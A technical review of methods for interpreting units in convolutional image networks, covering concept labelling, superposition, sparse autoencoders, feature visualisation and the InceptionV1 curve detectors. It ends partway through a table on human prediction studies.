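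MILAN's descriptions often scored little better than random ones. Some of them, such as "white areas" or "similar patterns", are hard to turn into a picture, so part of the low score may be due to the image generator. A unit may respond to white areas even if the generator could not draw them as intended.

The high scores for the other two methods are good evidence that the units respond selectively, and better evidence than a fit to the images that produced the label. But they are weak evidence that a label is complete. If a unit responds to all dogs and its label is "Labrador", generated images of Labradors will activate it strongly and the score will be very high. The dogs in the control set will lower the score only slightly, because they are a small part of that set. Oikarinen and colleagues point out that evaluations of this kind usually rely on measures that fail the missing labels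 test.

Top images therefore show only whether the unit fires on anything other than the concept, and generated images show only whether the concept makes it fire. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest combining the two, for example by measuring precision with human raters on real images and recall on generated ones, then calculating an F1-score.

### When the right word is missing

Every labelling method chooses from a list of concepts and uses a collection of images, and the label can change with either. When Bykov and colleagues applied INVERT to the layer of a ResNet-18 that averages the final activation maps, it labelled unit 154 "African chameleon". Earlier research had found that ImageNet networks can learn to rely on the Chinese watermarks on some of the photographs, so they added 50 images with Chinese text and 50 with Latin text to the original 50,000. The label for unit 154 changed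 to "Chinese text", with an AUC of 0.99.

The unit had not changed. The original list could not express its meaning, so the search returned the nearest available label. A missing word can therefore produce a confident wrong label as well as an unlabelled unit. A researcher who did not already suspect watermarks could not have told from the label "African chameleon" that it was wrong.

A longer vocabulary reduces this risk. In CoSy's comparison, CLIP-Dissect's 20,000 extra words gave it no clear advantage over INVERT's dataset labels in the four convolutional networks. All four had learned to predict those labels, so it is not surprising that the labels suit units close to the output. But in DINO, a transformer that learned without class labels, CLIP-Dissect's labels averaged 0.95 and INVERT's 0.73. Many of DINO's units may respond to things that ImageNet's classes do not name, which could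 explain the gap. The methods also choose labels differently, so the vocabulary may not be the whole explanation.

Labels also fitted less well in the earlier layers of a ResNet-18, whichever method produced them. Units there may respond to nothing in particular, or they may respond to contrasts, curves or textures that have no everyday name. The image generator may also produce poor images. Kopf and colleagues favour the explanation that low-level patterns are hard to put into words. Their scores alone cannot show which explanation is right, because a bad label and a meaningless unit both give an AUC near 0.5.

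Methods that compare masks are further limited to concepts that someone has outlined in the images. La Rosa and Gilpin's open-vocabulary method, also from 2025, replaces the human masks with masks made by a model. Researchers can then test concepts that no one has labelled, but a low score may come from errors in the model's masks.

Whether a label seems to fit a unit depends as much on the images used to test it as on the wording of the label. Oikarinen and colleagues cite research on BERT, a language model, in which neurons that seemed to have a clear meaning on one collection of text seemed to do something quite different on another. Similarly, the GoogLeNet unit with the highest IoU for "bus" got that label from Broden, but none of its top 100 images from ImageNet showed a bus. A label is safer if it also holds on a second dataset that contains different things that could be mistaken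 for the concept.

The watermark example suggests a test for a unit with no good label. A researcher guesses what the unit responds to, adds images of it and checks whether the score rises. If it rises sharply, the list lacked the word. If it doesn't, the guess was wrong, but another might be right, so repeated failures can't prove that the unit has no meaning. Researchers can also make a comparison with untrained networks, as La Rosa and colleagues did, to check whether the best label found so far is any better than one a search would return for random activations.

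## Single units compared with directions across many units

Every method above looks for a concept in one unit at a time, but a layer can also represent a concept in the pattern of activity across several units. Take two invented units, A and B, and four photographs:

| Photograph | A | B | A − B | A + B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog on a lawn | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Dog indoors | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Empty lawn | 1 | 2 | −1 | 3 |
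| Empty room | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 |

Unit A has the same value for a dog indoors and an empty lawn, and unit B has the same value for a dog on a lawn and an empty room, so no cut-off on either unit separates the photographs with dogs from those without. The difference A − B separates them perfectly, and the sum A + B perfectly separates the photographs with lawns from those without.

A − B and A + B are directions, with weights of (1, −1) and (1, 1). If each unit is an axis of a graph, each photograph is a point on the graph, and a set of weights gives a direction to measure along. A single unit is also a direction, with a weight of 1 on itself and 0 on all the others. A layer of 256 units has 256 single-unit directions and infinitely many mixed ones, so researchers need a reason to expect the single units to carry meaning.

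ReLU acts on each unit separately, which makes units different from mixed directions and may lead training to favour solutions in which concepts line up with units. O'Mahony, Andrearczyk and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors*, use the term "privileged basis" for a layer in which something encourages this alignment. Experiments are needed to show whether the encouragement is strong enough to matter.

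### Random directions judged by eye and by labels

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found no sign that single units are special. They ranked images the network had not seen in training by one unit's activation and looked at the top images, then did the same with random directions across many units. They tested AlexNet and a convolutional network that classifies handwritten digits.

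Szegedy and colleagues judged the top images for random directions to be just as coherent as those for single units. In the digit network, the top images for one unit were 0s, 5s and 6s, which they described as sharing a round lower stroke, while those for one random direction were nearly all 5s. They concluded that the whole space of activations carries the meaning, rather than individual units. Their evidence is rows of example images, such as those for four units and four random directions in the digit network. They gave no scores and did not report a blind comparison.

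In 2017, Bau and colleagues used Network Dissection's labels to compare single units with random directions. They applied a random rotation to the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on places. The rotation replaces each unit with a weighted sum of all 256, as (A − B)/√2 and (A + B)/√2 would replace A and B above. It loses no information.

Rotation reduced the number of different concepts with a detector by 80%. If the layer started with the 61 concepts in MIT CSAIL's list, about 12 remained. Smaller rotations removed fewer. If most directions were meaningful, a rotation would have changed which concepts matched but left their number about the same. Zhou and colleagues later applied ten random rotations to each of two AlexNets, one trained on places and one on ImageNet, and the number of concepts fell in both.

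Zhou and colleagues also checked that a network can learn from a rotated layer. They kept the convolutional layers fixed and retrained the remaining layers from scratch. Accuracy was 51.9% without the rotation and 51.7% with it.

The fall in detectors is strong evidence that units match labelled concepts better than arbitrary directions do. A random direction in a layer of 256 units typically gives each unit a weight of about 1/16, so it blends the responses of all of them. Bau and colleagues suggest that batch normalisation reduced the number of matched concepts for a similar reason. It puts all activations on a similar scale, which may let the network rotate its axes freely during training. They did not test this intuition.

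The two studies disagree partly because they set different standards. Szegedy and colleagues looked for something the top images had in common, and they could choose what that was after seeing the images. Many random directions could pass this test, because images with very high values along the same direction tend to have similar activation patterns across the layer. In the rotation test, a direction counted as a detector only if it matched a concept on Broden's list, and misses and false alarms over the whole dataset lowered its score.

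Zhou and colleagues show a case where the two standards conflict. After the rotation, the best direction for "head" had top images that looked highly consistent, but it matched the concept less well over the whole dataset, as measured by IoU. So it can be true both that random directions often have coherent top images and that few of them match a labelled concept. This also weakens the evidence from top images for single units, because a coherent set doesn't show that a unit has a special role if random directions produce such sets too.

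### How many units a concept needs

Units could be better than random directions and still worse than well-chosen ones. Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, tested this by learning a separate set of weights for each concept in Broden, mainly using an AlexNet trained on ImageNet. They set two tasks:

- Outlining: add up the units' activation masks, with a weight for each unit, to predict which pixels belong to the concept (682 concepts).
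- Recognition: average each unit's activation map, then take a weighted sum of the averages to predict whether the concept is in the image (1,189 concepts).

Only the recognition task uses directions in the strict sense. The outlining task reduces each activation to "active" or "inactive" before adding them up, so it is closer to a weighted vote.

They learned the weights on one set of images and compared the combination with the best single unit on another. In the last convolutional layer, the combination did at least as well for 76% of concepts in outlining and 88% in recognition. The exceptions were mostly concepts with few training images or, in outlining, very small objects. The learning process probably failed to find good weights for these concepts, so they are weak evidence that one unit is enough.

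Fong and Vedaldi tested how many units a concept needs by limiting the combination to the units with the largest weights. Outlining worked best with about 8 units for parts and materials, 16 for objects and 128 for colours. Recognising scenes took about 15 units, and recognition of most other categories stopped improving by 50. These figures are the number of units an observer needs to detect a concept as accurately as possible, and the network itself may rely on fewer units or different ones.

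The best single unit for a concept often missed it entirely. For "dog" and "train", that unit's mask did not overlap the concept in many of the images that contained it, often because no activation passed the cut-off. Still, for 82% of concepts in the last convolutional layer, units with a higher IoU on their own tended to receive larger weights in the combination.

Fong and Vedaldi also counted how many concepts each unit was best for. In the outlining task, about 15% of first-layer units were best for at least 20 concepts each, while many units in other layers were best for none. Some sharing was inevitable, since the last convolutional layer has 256 units for 682 concepts, or 2.7 concepts per unit. A shared unit is not necessarily polysemantic. Unit 66 in that layer matched sheep, horses and cows, apparently because it responds to the torsos of farm animals.

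Together with the rotation test, these results show that a single unit is much more likely than a random direction to match a labelled concept. For most concepts, though, a direction chosen for that concept matches better still.

### More features than units

Fong and Vedaldi note that a layer usually has far fewer units than the number of concepts a network may need. A network might get around this through superposition, which *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) describes as encoding more features (properties of the input that the network represents) than there are perpendicular directions. A layer has as many perpendicular directions as it has units.

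Suppose a layer has two units but has to represent dogs, lamps and cars. It can give each feature its own direction, with the three directions spread evenly around a circle. The next layer reads a feature by taking a weighted sum of the two units' activations, with the weights set by that feature's direction.

| In the image | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Dog reading | Lamp reading | Car reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
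| Dog | 0.5 | 0.87 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Lamp | 0.5 | −0.87 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Car | −1 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| Dog and lamp | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |

When only one feature is present, the readings for the other two are negative. ReLU turns them into zeros, so the next layer gets the correct values for all three features from two units. When a dog and a lamp appear together, their readings both drop to 0.5. When all three features appear, the units' values cancel out and every reading is zero. The scheme works only if the features rarely occur together.

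A larger layer, such as one with 256 units, can hold many more features than it has units, provided that each image contains only a few of them. Two random directions in a layer of this size are nearly perpendicular, so a feature with a strength of 1 typically changes another feature's reading by only about 1/16. These errors partly cancel, and with *k* other features present they add up to roughly √*k*/16, which is about 0.13 for four features and 0.63 for a hundred.

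Superposition predicts polysemantic units because there are not enough units to give each feature its own. In the table, unit 1 is positive for both dogs and lamps, although the next layer can separate them. Superposition also predicts which features will share a unit. Hesse, Fischer and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks*, give the example of a beak and a car mirror, which seldom appear in the same picture and so seldom interfere with each other.

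Hesse and colleagues point out that a network may also mix concepts because nothing makes it line them up with its units. Units A and B at the start of this section, for example, mix two concepts even though there are enough units for both. A unit may also seem polysemantic because people have not noticed what its concepts have in common.

Widening a layer could help distinguish these explanations, because extra units relieve a shortage of units without otherwise favouring the alignment of concepts with single units. In Zhou and colleagues' widened AlexNets, the number of matched concepts soon levelled off, which is consistent with a shortage that the first increase mostly relieved. But a wider layer also has more chances to match a concept, and the experiment did not count polysemantic units. The estimates that 31% or 85% of units are polysemantic don't distinguish the explanations either,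 since all three allow for many such units.

Directions are also an imperfect way to describe features in networks with ReLU, because the same direction can have different effects at different strengths. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* points out that scaling up a layer's activations can switch units in later layers on or off. If a feature were simply a direction, scaling up the activations should make the feature stronger without changing what it is.

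### Finding directions for the concepts in a mixed unit

Researchers may be able to recover the features that a polysemantic unit combines as separate directions. O'Mahony and colleagues start with the 100 images that activate a unit most. For each image, they record the average activation of every unit in the layer, then they cluster the images with similar patterns. They use the average pattern of each cluster as a direction, which they call a concept vector.

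They applied this method to a 2,048-unit late layer of Inception V3, a convolutional network. Unit 35 responded to apples, sports and a few net-like patterns. The method found one direction for apples and another for sports, but discarded the nets because fewer than five images showed them. Most of the units they analysed in this layer were polysemantic to some extent.

Eight people checked the directions from the first eight units. They picked out an intruder from a set of images every time and agreed with the given labels 97% of the time, which is good evidence that the top images for each direction share a theme. But the intruder came from another direction for the same unit, so the task was sometimes as easy as telling a football pitch from an apple. The test also did not include random directions for comparison, and these can have coherent top images too.

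The number of concepts also depends on how different two clusters must be to count as separate. For example, Unit 1 responded to underwater scenes, which the method split into scuba divers and general underwater scenes such as coral under one setting but kept together under another.

### Sparse autoencoders and curve detectors

A sparse autoencoder looks for directions in a whole layer at once. It is a small extra network that learns to rewrite each pattern of activation **x** as

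**x** ≈ **b** + *f*₁**d**₁ + *f*₂**d**₂ + …,

where **b** is a constant, each **d** is a learned direction and each *f* is the strength of that direction at one position in one image. Training penalises large total strengths, so most of them end up at zero. The autoencoder can have many more directions than the layer has units, which is what superposition calls for.

Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained such autoencoders on five early layers of InceptionV1, another name for GoogLeNet. Earlier researchers had found units in these layers that respond to curves at particular angles, but none for some angles. Using the autoencoders, Gorton found directions that respond to curves at several of the missing angles. Gorton tested these directions on artificial curves of many angles and sizes. This test gives better evidence than looking at the images that activate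 a direction most, because it includes curves that should not activate it.

Gorton also examined unit 359, which responds to curves at two very different angles. The autoencoder split it mainly into three directions, one for each curve and one that still responded to both. When she increased the penalty, the combined direction became weaker and the other two stronger. This supports the idea that the unit mixes two features, but the result depends on a setting the researcher chooses. Gorton presents her results as examples and does not claim to have shown systematically that they are typical.

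The curve detectors may also fit poorly with the idea of one direction per feature. A curve's angle can take any value around a circle, so a layer needs at least two numbers to represent it, such as its sine and cosine. Any single direction through that circle responds to a range of neighbouring angles, so someone who looks for directions one at a time will find a series of overlapping "curve detectors".

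*Structuring Sparsity* (2026) reports that in InceptionV1, both the units and an autoencoder's directions split up a single circular representation of the curve's angle. A method that can assign several dimensions to one feature recovered the whole circle as one block, which was active for curves at every angle. On this account, Gorton's missing detectors represent further parts of a feature that the known units already partly covered. Each unit is still selective for certain curves, but a label such as "a curve at 45 degrees" describes only part of what the network represents.

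There may be no single correct set of directions. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, review evidence that autoencoders trained separately on a network's activity can find different individual directions, even when those directions together span much the same space. They therefore recommend treating the choice between units, directions and larger structures as a hypothesis to test.

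### Splitting a unit without changing the network

An autoencoder only approximates the original activations. In 2025, Hesse and colleagues split a unit exactly by dividing up its incoming weights. They looked for units in the second-to-last layer of a ResNet-50 that matter for two ImageNet classes but receive input from different units in the previous layer for each class. Unit 1660, which responds to digital clocks and cauliflowers, scored 0.47 on a scale where 1 means that both classes activate it through the same mix of earlier units. This was just under their limit of 0.5.

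They sort the unit's incoming connections into those that mainly serve clocks (C), those that mainly serve cauliflowers (F) and the rest (R). They then replace the unit with three new ones. The first keeps C and R, the second keeps F and R, and the third keeps only R. Adding the first two and subtracting the third gives

(C + R) + (F + R) − R = C + F + R,

which is the original unit, so the network's answers do not change.

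The split separated the responses to the two classes well on images that Hesse and colleagues had not used to make it. Over all the units that met their criterion, the new unit for a class averaged 114% or 125% of the original activation on images of that class, and −9% or −21% on images of the other class. The third unit stayed close to zero.

However, a unit that detects one property through two different sets of earlier units would also meet the criterion, so meeting it does not establish that the two responses have nothing in common. The method also needs class labels and handles only two concepts at a time. Later layers still receive only the sum, so a successful split shows what the unit combines but not that the network ever treats the parts separately.

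*DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) splits a unit into subunits without needing labels. It finds the positions that activate the unit most, records how much each unit in the previous layer contributed there, and clusters those contributions. Each cluster becomes a subunit with its own share of the incoming weights, and the subunits add up exactly to the original unit.

The main results are for DINOv2, a vision transformer, so they are only indirect evidence about convolutional units. The table compares DUNE with three kinds of sparse autoencoder. "Coherence" measures how similar a unit's top images are, and "prediction" measures how well a single concept predicts its activation over the whole probing dataset. Higher is better for both.

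| Representation | Coherence | Prediction | Classification accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original units | 36.2 | 10.5 | 84.3% |
| JumpReLU autoencoder | 22.6 | 8.1 | 84.3% |
| Archetypal autoencoder | 51.6 | 33.0 | 81.3% |
| Matching pursuit autoencoder | 56.9 | 31.8 | 82.9% |
| DUNE | 64.9 | 34.1 | 84.3% |

The prediction score matters most for a full description, because it includes weak activations. Splitting the units more than tripled this score. DUNE scores only slightly higher than the archetypal autoencoder, so its clearer advantage is that it leaves the network's accuracy unchanged.

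Bağcı and colleagues acknowledge that their subunits are less tidy than an autoencoder's directions. Most subunits are active to some degree on most inputs, and some of their values are negative. Because the method splits each unit separately, subunits of different units may also represent the same concept.

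## How feature visualisation makes a picture of a unit's preferred input

Most of the methods so far use existing images to describe a unit or a direction. Feature visualisation makes a new image by adjusting the pixels until the unit's activation is very high.

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, point out that a photograph of a bird on a branch does not show whether a unit responds to the bird or the branch. This is one reason to synthesise an image instead. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, argue that a synthesised image can separate what causes a response from what merely appears alongside the cause. How well it does so depends on how the researcher makes the image.

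### Changing the pixels instead of the weights

Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, introduced the basic method, which they called activation maximisation:

1. Start with an image in which every pixel has a random value.
2. Run it through the trained network and record the unit's activation.
3. Calculate the gradient, which gives the rate at which the activation would rise or fall if each pixel became slightly brighter.
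4. Change every pixel by a small step in the direction that raises the activation.
5. Rescale the image so that its overall size, or norm, stays fixed.
6. Repeat from step 2 until the activation stops rising much.

Training uses the same kind of gradient to adjust a network's weights. Here the weights stay fixed and the program adjusts the image.

The 3 × 3 filter from the first example has weights of −1 on the left, 0 in the middle and 1 on the right. For simplicity, we start with nine grey pixels of 0.5 instead of noise, and limit pixels to values from 0 to 1 instead of fixing the norm. The sum is then 3 × 0.5 − 3 × 0.5 = 0. Brightening a pixel on the right raises the sum, brightening one on the left lowers it by the same amount, and the middle pixels have no effect, so the gradient is the filter. A step of 0.1 changes the left column to 0.4 and the right column to 0.6, which raises the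 sum to 0.6. After five steps, the left column is black, the right column is white and the sum is 3.

The middle column is still grey. The program never changes it because it doesn't affect the unit's output. If the image had started as noise, that column would still be noise.

In deeper layers, the gradient depends on the current image, so the program has to recalculate it at every step. The program may stop at a local peak, an image that no small change can improve even though a very different image would activate the unit more. It calculates the gradient of the unit's sum before ReLU, because after ReLU an inactive unit has a gradient of zero, which doesn't show how to change the pixels.

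A convolutional unit produces a map of activations, one for each position, so the researcher must also choose what to maximise. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert describe maximising either a single position or the whole channel, and mostly used the channel. Maximising a single position can change only the pixels in its receptive field. Every copy of a pattern adds to the channel's total, so a channel picture filled with repeated shapes doesn't show that the unit responds to repetition.

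Most later methods add a penalty for unnatural images. In the 2019 survey, Nguyen and colleagues write the objective as

best image = arg max over **x** of [*a*(**x**) − *R*(**x**)].

Here **x** is the image, written as a list of pixel values, and *a*(**x**) is the unit's activation on it. *R*(**x**) is the penalty, a number that is larger for images the researcher wants to avoid. "Arg max" means the image for which the expression in brackets is highest. Each step changes the image as follows:

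**x**ₜ₊₁ = **x**ₜ + ε₁ ∂*a*/∂**x**ₜ − ε₂ ∂*R*/∂**x**ₜ,

where *t* counts the steps and the two fractions are the gradients of the activation and the penalty. The researcher chooses the step sizes ε₁ and ε₂, and a larger ε₂ gives the penalty more influence over the picture.

Erhan and colleagues tested two older kinds of network rather than convolutional ones, and trained them on handwritten digits and on patches of photographs 12 pixels wide. For each unit, most of the nine random starts they tried led to roughly the same pattern, which suggested that the unit's response had one main peak. With patches 20 pixels wide, different starts no longer led to a single result. Their finding is therefore weak evidence that a unit in a network for full photographs has only one preferred input.

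### Why the plain method produces noise

Without a penalty, the method usually produces an image full of fine, meaningless patterns. Nguyen and colleagues show such an image for the "bell pepper" output of CaffeNet, a version of AlexNet. The network classifies the image as a bell pepper, but nobody would recognise a pepper in it.

The program maximises only the unit's activation, and very few possible images look like photographs. CaffeNet's input is 227 pixels wide, so the program can adjust 227 × 227 × 3 = 154,587 numbers. If a barely visible change to each one raised the activation by 0.0001, changing them all would raise it by about 15. A faint pattern across the whole image can therefore have a large effect without forming any shape. Adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to make a network give a wrong answer, exploit the same weakness.

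Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert suspect that strides and pooling also contribute to the patterns, which they say nobody fully understands. In the 5 × 5 example at the start, the filter moves with a stride of 2, so it covers the image's five columns 1, 2, 1, 2 and 1 times as it moves across. The same happens with the rows, so some pixels affect four sums and others only one or two. The gradient is therefore uneven in a regular checkerboard pattern, whatever the unit responds to.

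### What each remedy adds to the picture

A smoothness penalty targets the noise directly. One version, total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. A row with the values 0, 1, 0, 1 has a total variation of 3, and a row with 0, 0, 1, 1 has a total variation of 1, so the penalty favours the second. Blurring the image slightly at every step has a similar effect. Both methods also weaken real edges and fine textures, so the picture for a unit that responds to wire mesh may look much softer than mesh.

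The program can also randomly shift the image by a few pixels, turn it slightly and resize it before each step, so that only patterns that activate the unit across these changes build up. Fine noise tends to lose its effect when it moves because it depends on exact alignment with the filters, while a broad shape keeps most of its effect. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert used two random shifts, of up to 16 and 8 pixels, rotations of up to 5 degrees and scale changes of up to 5%, over 2,560 steps. With these settings, a picture is unlikely to show a preference that depends on a difference of one or two degrees, even if the unit has one.

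The program can also optimise frequencies instead of pixels. Any image is a sum of waves, from broad ones that cross the whole picture to fine ones that alternate from pixel to pixel. The program adjusts the strengths of these waves, scaled so that fine ones do not dominate, and treats colours in a similar way. Each step changes many pixels together. The program can still produce any image, and the best images stay the same, but it takes a different route and may reach a different local peak. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert got much better pictures this way, but could not tell whether the change only speeds up the search or also favours certain results.

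In 2023, Fel and colleagues restricted the frequencies further. They fixed the strength of each wave at its average over natural photographs and optimised only the positions of its peaks. This prevents fine waves from dominating the picture. It also gives every unit's picture the same balance of coarse and fine detail, even if the unit responds only to fine stripes.

Learned priors constrain the picture most. In one method that Nguyen and colleagues describe, a second network, the generator, learns to turn a code of 4,096 numbers into a realistic image. The program then adjusts the code **h** instead of the pixels to maximise *a*(*G*(**h**)) − *R*(**h**), where *G*(**h**) is the image the generator produces. The results look much more like photographs because the program can only reach images that the generator can produce.

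For a bell pepper unit, pixel-based methods tend to produce scattered pieces of pepper. The network may have learned only local details, such as shiny green skin, or it may have learned the whole shape as well. Nguyen and colleagues point out that adding more pieces is an easy way to raise the activation by changing pixels, so the pieces could appear even if the network has learned the whole shape. A generator that has learned to draw whole peppers doesn't settle the question, because it might draw one even if the unit responded only to the skin.

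Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert order the remedies by how strongly they constrain the picture. With no constraint, the method finds adversarial noise, and with the strongest constraint it amounts to searching a dataset, with the same misleading correlations. Every picture in between depends on both the unit and the constraint. A feature that appears under several different constraints is more likely to come from the unit than one that appears under only one.

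Much of the progress has been in making the pictures more recognisable. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) combined several new penalties for this purpose. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) write that later refinements, including that of Fel and colleagues, made the pictures more intuitively appealing. A more recognisable picture is easier to name but not necessarily a more accurate guide to the unit. Geirhos and colleagues also question whether networks process such pictures the way they process photographs.

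### Several preferences behind one picture

Each run of the program follows one path to one peak in the unit's activation. If a unit responds to two kinds of image, the picture may show only one of them or mix parts of both. Running the program from several random starts often doesn't help, because the pictures tend to be similar.

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, chose the starting images more carefully. For an output unit such as "bell pepper", they took the roughly 1,300 training photographs of that class and recorded the activations each one produced in a late layer. They grouped the photographs into ten clusters with similar activations, averaged the 15 photographs nearest each cluster's centre, and started the optimisation from each blurred average.

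The "bell pepper" unit gave separate pictures of red, yellow and green peppers. The "grocery store" unit gave rows of produce, a scene with a cashier and the front of a shop, and the "movie theater" unit gave the inside and the outside of a cinema. Nguyen and colleagues also clustered the 1,000 validation images that activated each hidden unit most. They found several kinds of preferred image in every layer, and more in later layers.

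The researcher chooses the number of clusters, so the number of pictures doesn't show how many kinds of input a unit prefers. Some of the ten pictures for fishing reels differ mainly in their background. The starting image is also an average of real photographs, and parts of it may remain in the final picture. The pictures are good evidence that very different images can activate one unit, but weaker evidence that the unit responds to them as distinct kinds of input.

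Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert instead make several pictures at once and add a diversity term, which rewards them for being different from each other. For each picture *i*, they calculate a table *G*ᵢ that records which of a layer's units tend to be active at the same positions. The table captures texture and style more than the position of objects. The diversity term is

*C* = −Σ cos(*G*ᵢ, *G*ⱼ), summed over all pairs of different pictures,

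where the cosine is 1 if two tables have the same pattern and lower if they differ. The program maximises *C* together with the unit's activation on each picture. Cadena, Weis and colleagues (2018) likewise search for a batch of images that all activate a unit strongly while differing as much as possible, in order to find out which changes to an image leave the response intact.

The diversity term changed the interpretation of unit 143 in one layer of GoogLeNet. The ordinary picture showed eyes and downward curves, which suggested the top of a dog's head. Some of the diverse pictures had no eyes and one had upward curves, so fur texture became the better guess. Photographs broadly confirmed this, and included a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur. The first picture showed something that activates the unit, but "the top of a dog's head" was too narrow a description of what the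 unit responds to.

For unit 55 in a later layer, the diverse pictures showed cats, foxes and cars. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) argue in *Zoom In* that this unit does not respond to a feature shared by cats and cars, because its pictures contain whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts as separate details. Such pictures are better evidence that a unit is polysemantic than a formula with unrelated words, since a property common to the things those words name, such as vertical rails, would probably be visible in the pictures.

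However, pushing the pictures to differ can itself add unrelated details, such as the eyes that Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert mention. In their 2019 survey, Nguyen and colleagues ask how different the pictures should be, and by what measure. Neither question has an obvious answer, so a detail that appears in only one picture of a diverse set needs checking against photographs.

Maximising one unit's activation can also raise other units' activations. An image made to maximise the output for "hartebeest" is likely to strongly activate "impala" too, because the two antelopes look alike. In the 2016 experiments, CaffeNet ranked "custard apple" or "fig" first for some of the pictures made for "grocery store". These pictures show something that activates the unit, but not necessarily what distinguishes that unit from others.

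These pictures don't show what moderately activates a unit, however many are made, because maximisation finds only the highest activations. Suppose two units both reach their highest activation, 50, on the same picture of a dog. One gives 20 for cats and 0 for cars, and the other does the reverse. Their best images are identical, although the units respond differently to most photographs. A researcher can also minimise the activation to find what suppresses a unit, but that shows only the other extreme. Geirhos and colleagues note that visualisations usually produce much higher activations than natural images do, so the picture may push the unit outside its normal range.

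### The curve detectors of InceptionV1

The most thorough case that units have the meaning their pictures suggest comes from mixed3b, an early layer of InceptionV1. Researchers visualised ten of its units, and each picture showed a curve at a different angle, which suggested that each unit detects curves of one orientation. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) divided that idea into four claims and tested them separately.

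| Claim | Main evidence they give |
|---|---|
| The units respond to curves, not to something that accompanies curves | Visualisations, and tracing which earlier units caused a response |
| They respond to curves of many sizes, colours and textures | Drawn curves |
| They have no important second function | Photographs from all levels of activation |
| Together they cover all orientations | Rotated photographs |

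Olah and colleagues argue in *Zoom In* that the picture establishes a causal link, since everything in it was added to make the unit fire more. This is good reason to think that something in the picture activates the unit, and the curves persisted even with a diversity term. But the pictures also contain contrasting colours on either side of the curve and small lines crossing it at right angles. The picture alone doesn't show how much the curve, the colours and the lines each contribute.

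Photographs can show how a unit responds to inputs other than the preferred one in the picture. Cammarata and colleagues sampled images from the whole range of one unit's activation, including values below zero before ReLU. The highest activations came from clear curves like the one in the picture, and weaker ones from curves that were too flat or slightly turned. Values near zero came mostly from straight lines or images without arcs, and the most negative values came from curves more than 45 degrees away from the preferred angle.

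Cammarata then labelled over 800 images by hand without seeing the activations. The labels matched the levels of activation well, but he had noticed no curve in many of the images that activated the unit. To find out why, the team multiplied the activations in the previous layer by the unit's weights and turned the result into a picture. These pictures often revealed faint curves. They are not fully independent evidence, though, because earlier curve detectors supply much of the unit's input. If one of those detectors fired by mistake, the picture would still show a curve.

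The unit is active in only about 11% of cases, and usually weakly, so clear curves make up a tiny share of the cases in which it fires. Cammarata and colleagues therefore weighted each case by its activation. For example, if a unit's activation is 1 on ninety images and 50 on two others, those two contribute 100 of a total of 190. By this measure, clear and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the unit's output. Cammarata and colleagues attribute the rest to labelling errors and noisy images. That may be right, but 45% is a large share, so the claim that the unit has no second function is less secure than the claim that it responds to curves.

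Drawn curves give the clearest evidence, because the experimenter can change one property at a time. Some drawings raised the unit's activation to 24 standard deviations above its average on photographs. The strongest responses came from curves whose orientation and curvature resembled those in the visualisation, while filling in the shape or changing its colour made little difference. Drawn angles activated the unit more as their corners became rounder, as expected of a curve detector. However, some barely visible changes in angle or curvature moved the activation by several standard deviations, so "a curve at this angle" predicts the response only roughly.

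When the researchers rotated photographs that activated one unit, its response faded and the next unit's response grew. But the ten units leave gaps at some angles. Units that respond to curves at two angles partly fill these gaps, as do the directions Gorton later found with sparse autoencoders. The fourth claim holds better for the layer as a whole than for the ten single units.

Olah and colleagues used the weights to explain how the response arises. They found that each unit has positive connections to earlier curve detectors of similar orientation, arranged along the shape of the curve, and negative connections to detectors of opposing orientation. They saw no sign of a second function in the weights, though they could not explain many of the small weights. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) set the weights of a small network by hand, following this design. Its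 units responded to drawn curves of many sizes and angles in approximately the same way as the originals. This is strong evidence that the design is enough to produce the response to curves, but a test on drawn curves cannot show what else the original units respond to.

The case would be almost as strong without the visualisation. The picture suggested the hypothesis, including the right shape and angle, and Cammarata and colleagues say they understood the basics at first glance. But on its own it would support only a plausible guess about the strongest responses. The drawings establish the causal link more cleanly, and only the other tests cover weak responses, different sizes and the connections that produce the response.

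Curves are also unusually easy to test, since anyone can draw them and the units are only a few layers from the input. To test a unit that seems to detect dog heads, Olah and colleagues suggest making images with a 3D model, but they also regard a visualisation together with photographs as a strong argument on its own. Unit 406, in the layer after the curve detectors, shows why the photographs are necessary. It responds to the tops of cups and pans seen from an angle, but before photographs revealed this, it looked like a detector of upward curves with confusing responses at two other orientations.

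## Whether people can predict a unit's response from pictures

The pictures for the curve detectors are easy to interpret, but those for a typical unit may not be. Researchers can test this by showing people a unit's pictures and asking them to predict its response to new images.

### Choosing between two photographs

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) describes a task that tests whether people can predict a unit's response from pictures. A participant studies two groups of reference images, usually nine that activate the unit strongly and nine that activate it weakly. The participant then picks which of two new photographs, the query images, activates the unit more. Random guessing gives 50% accuracy.

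The units came from GoogLeNet, and a unit's response was the average of its activation map. The reference images were either feature visualisations, made with Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert's method, or natural exemplars, which are real photographs from a dataset.

| Experiment | Reference images | Correct with visualisations | Correct with natural exemplars |
|---|---|---|---|
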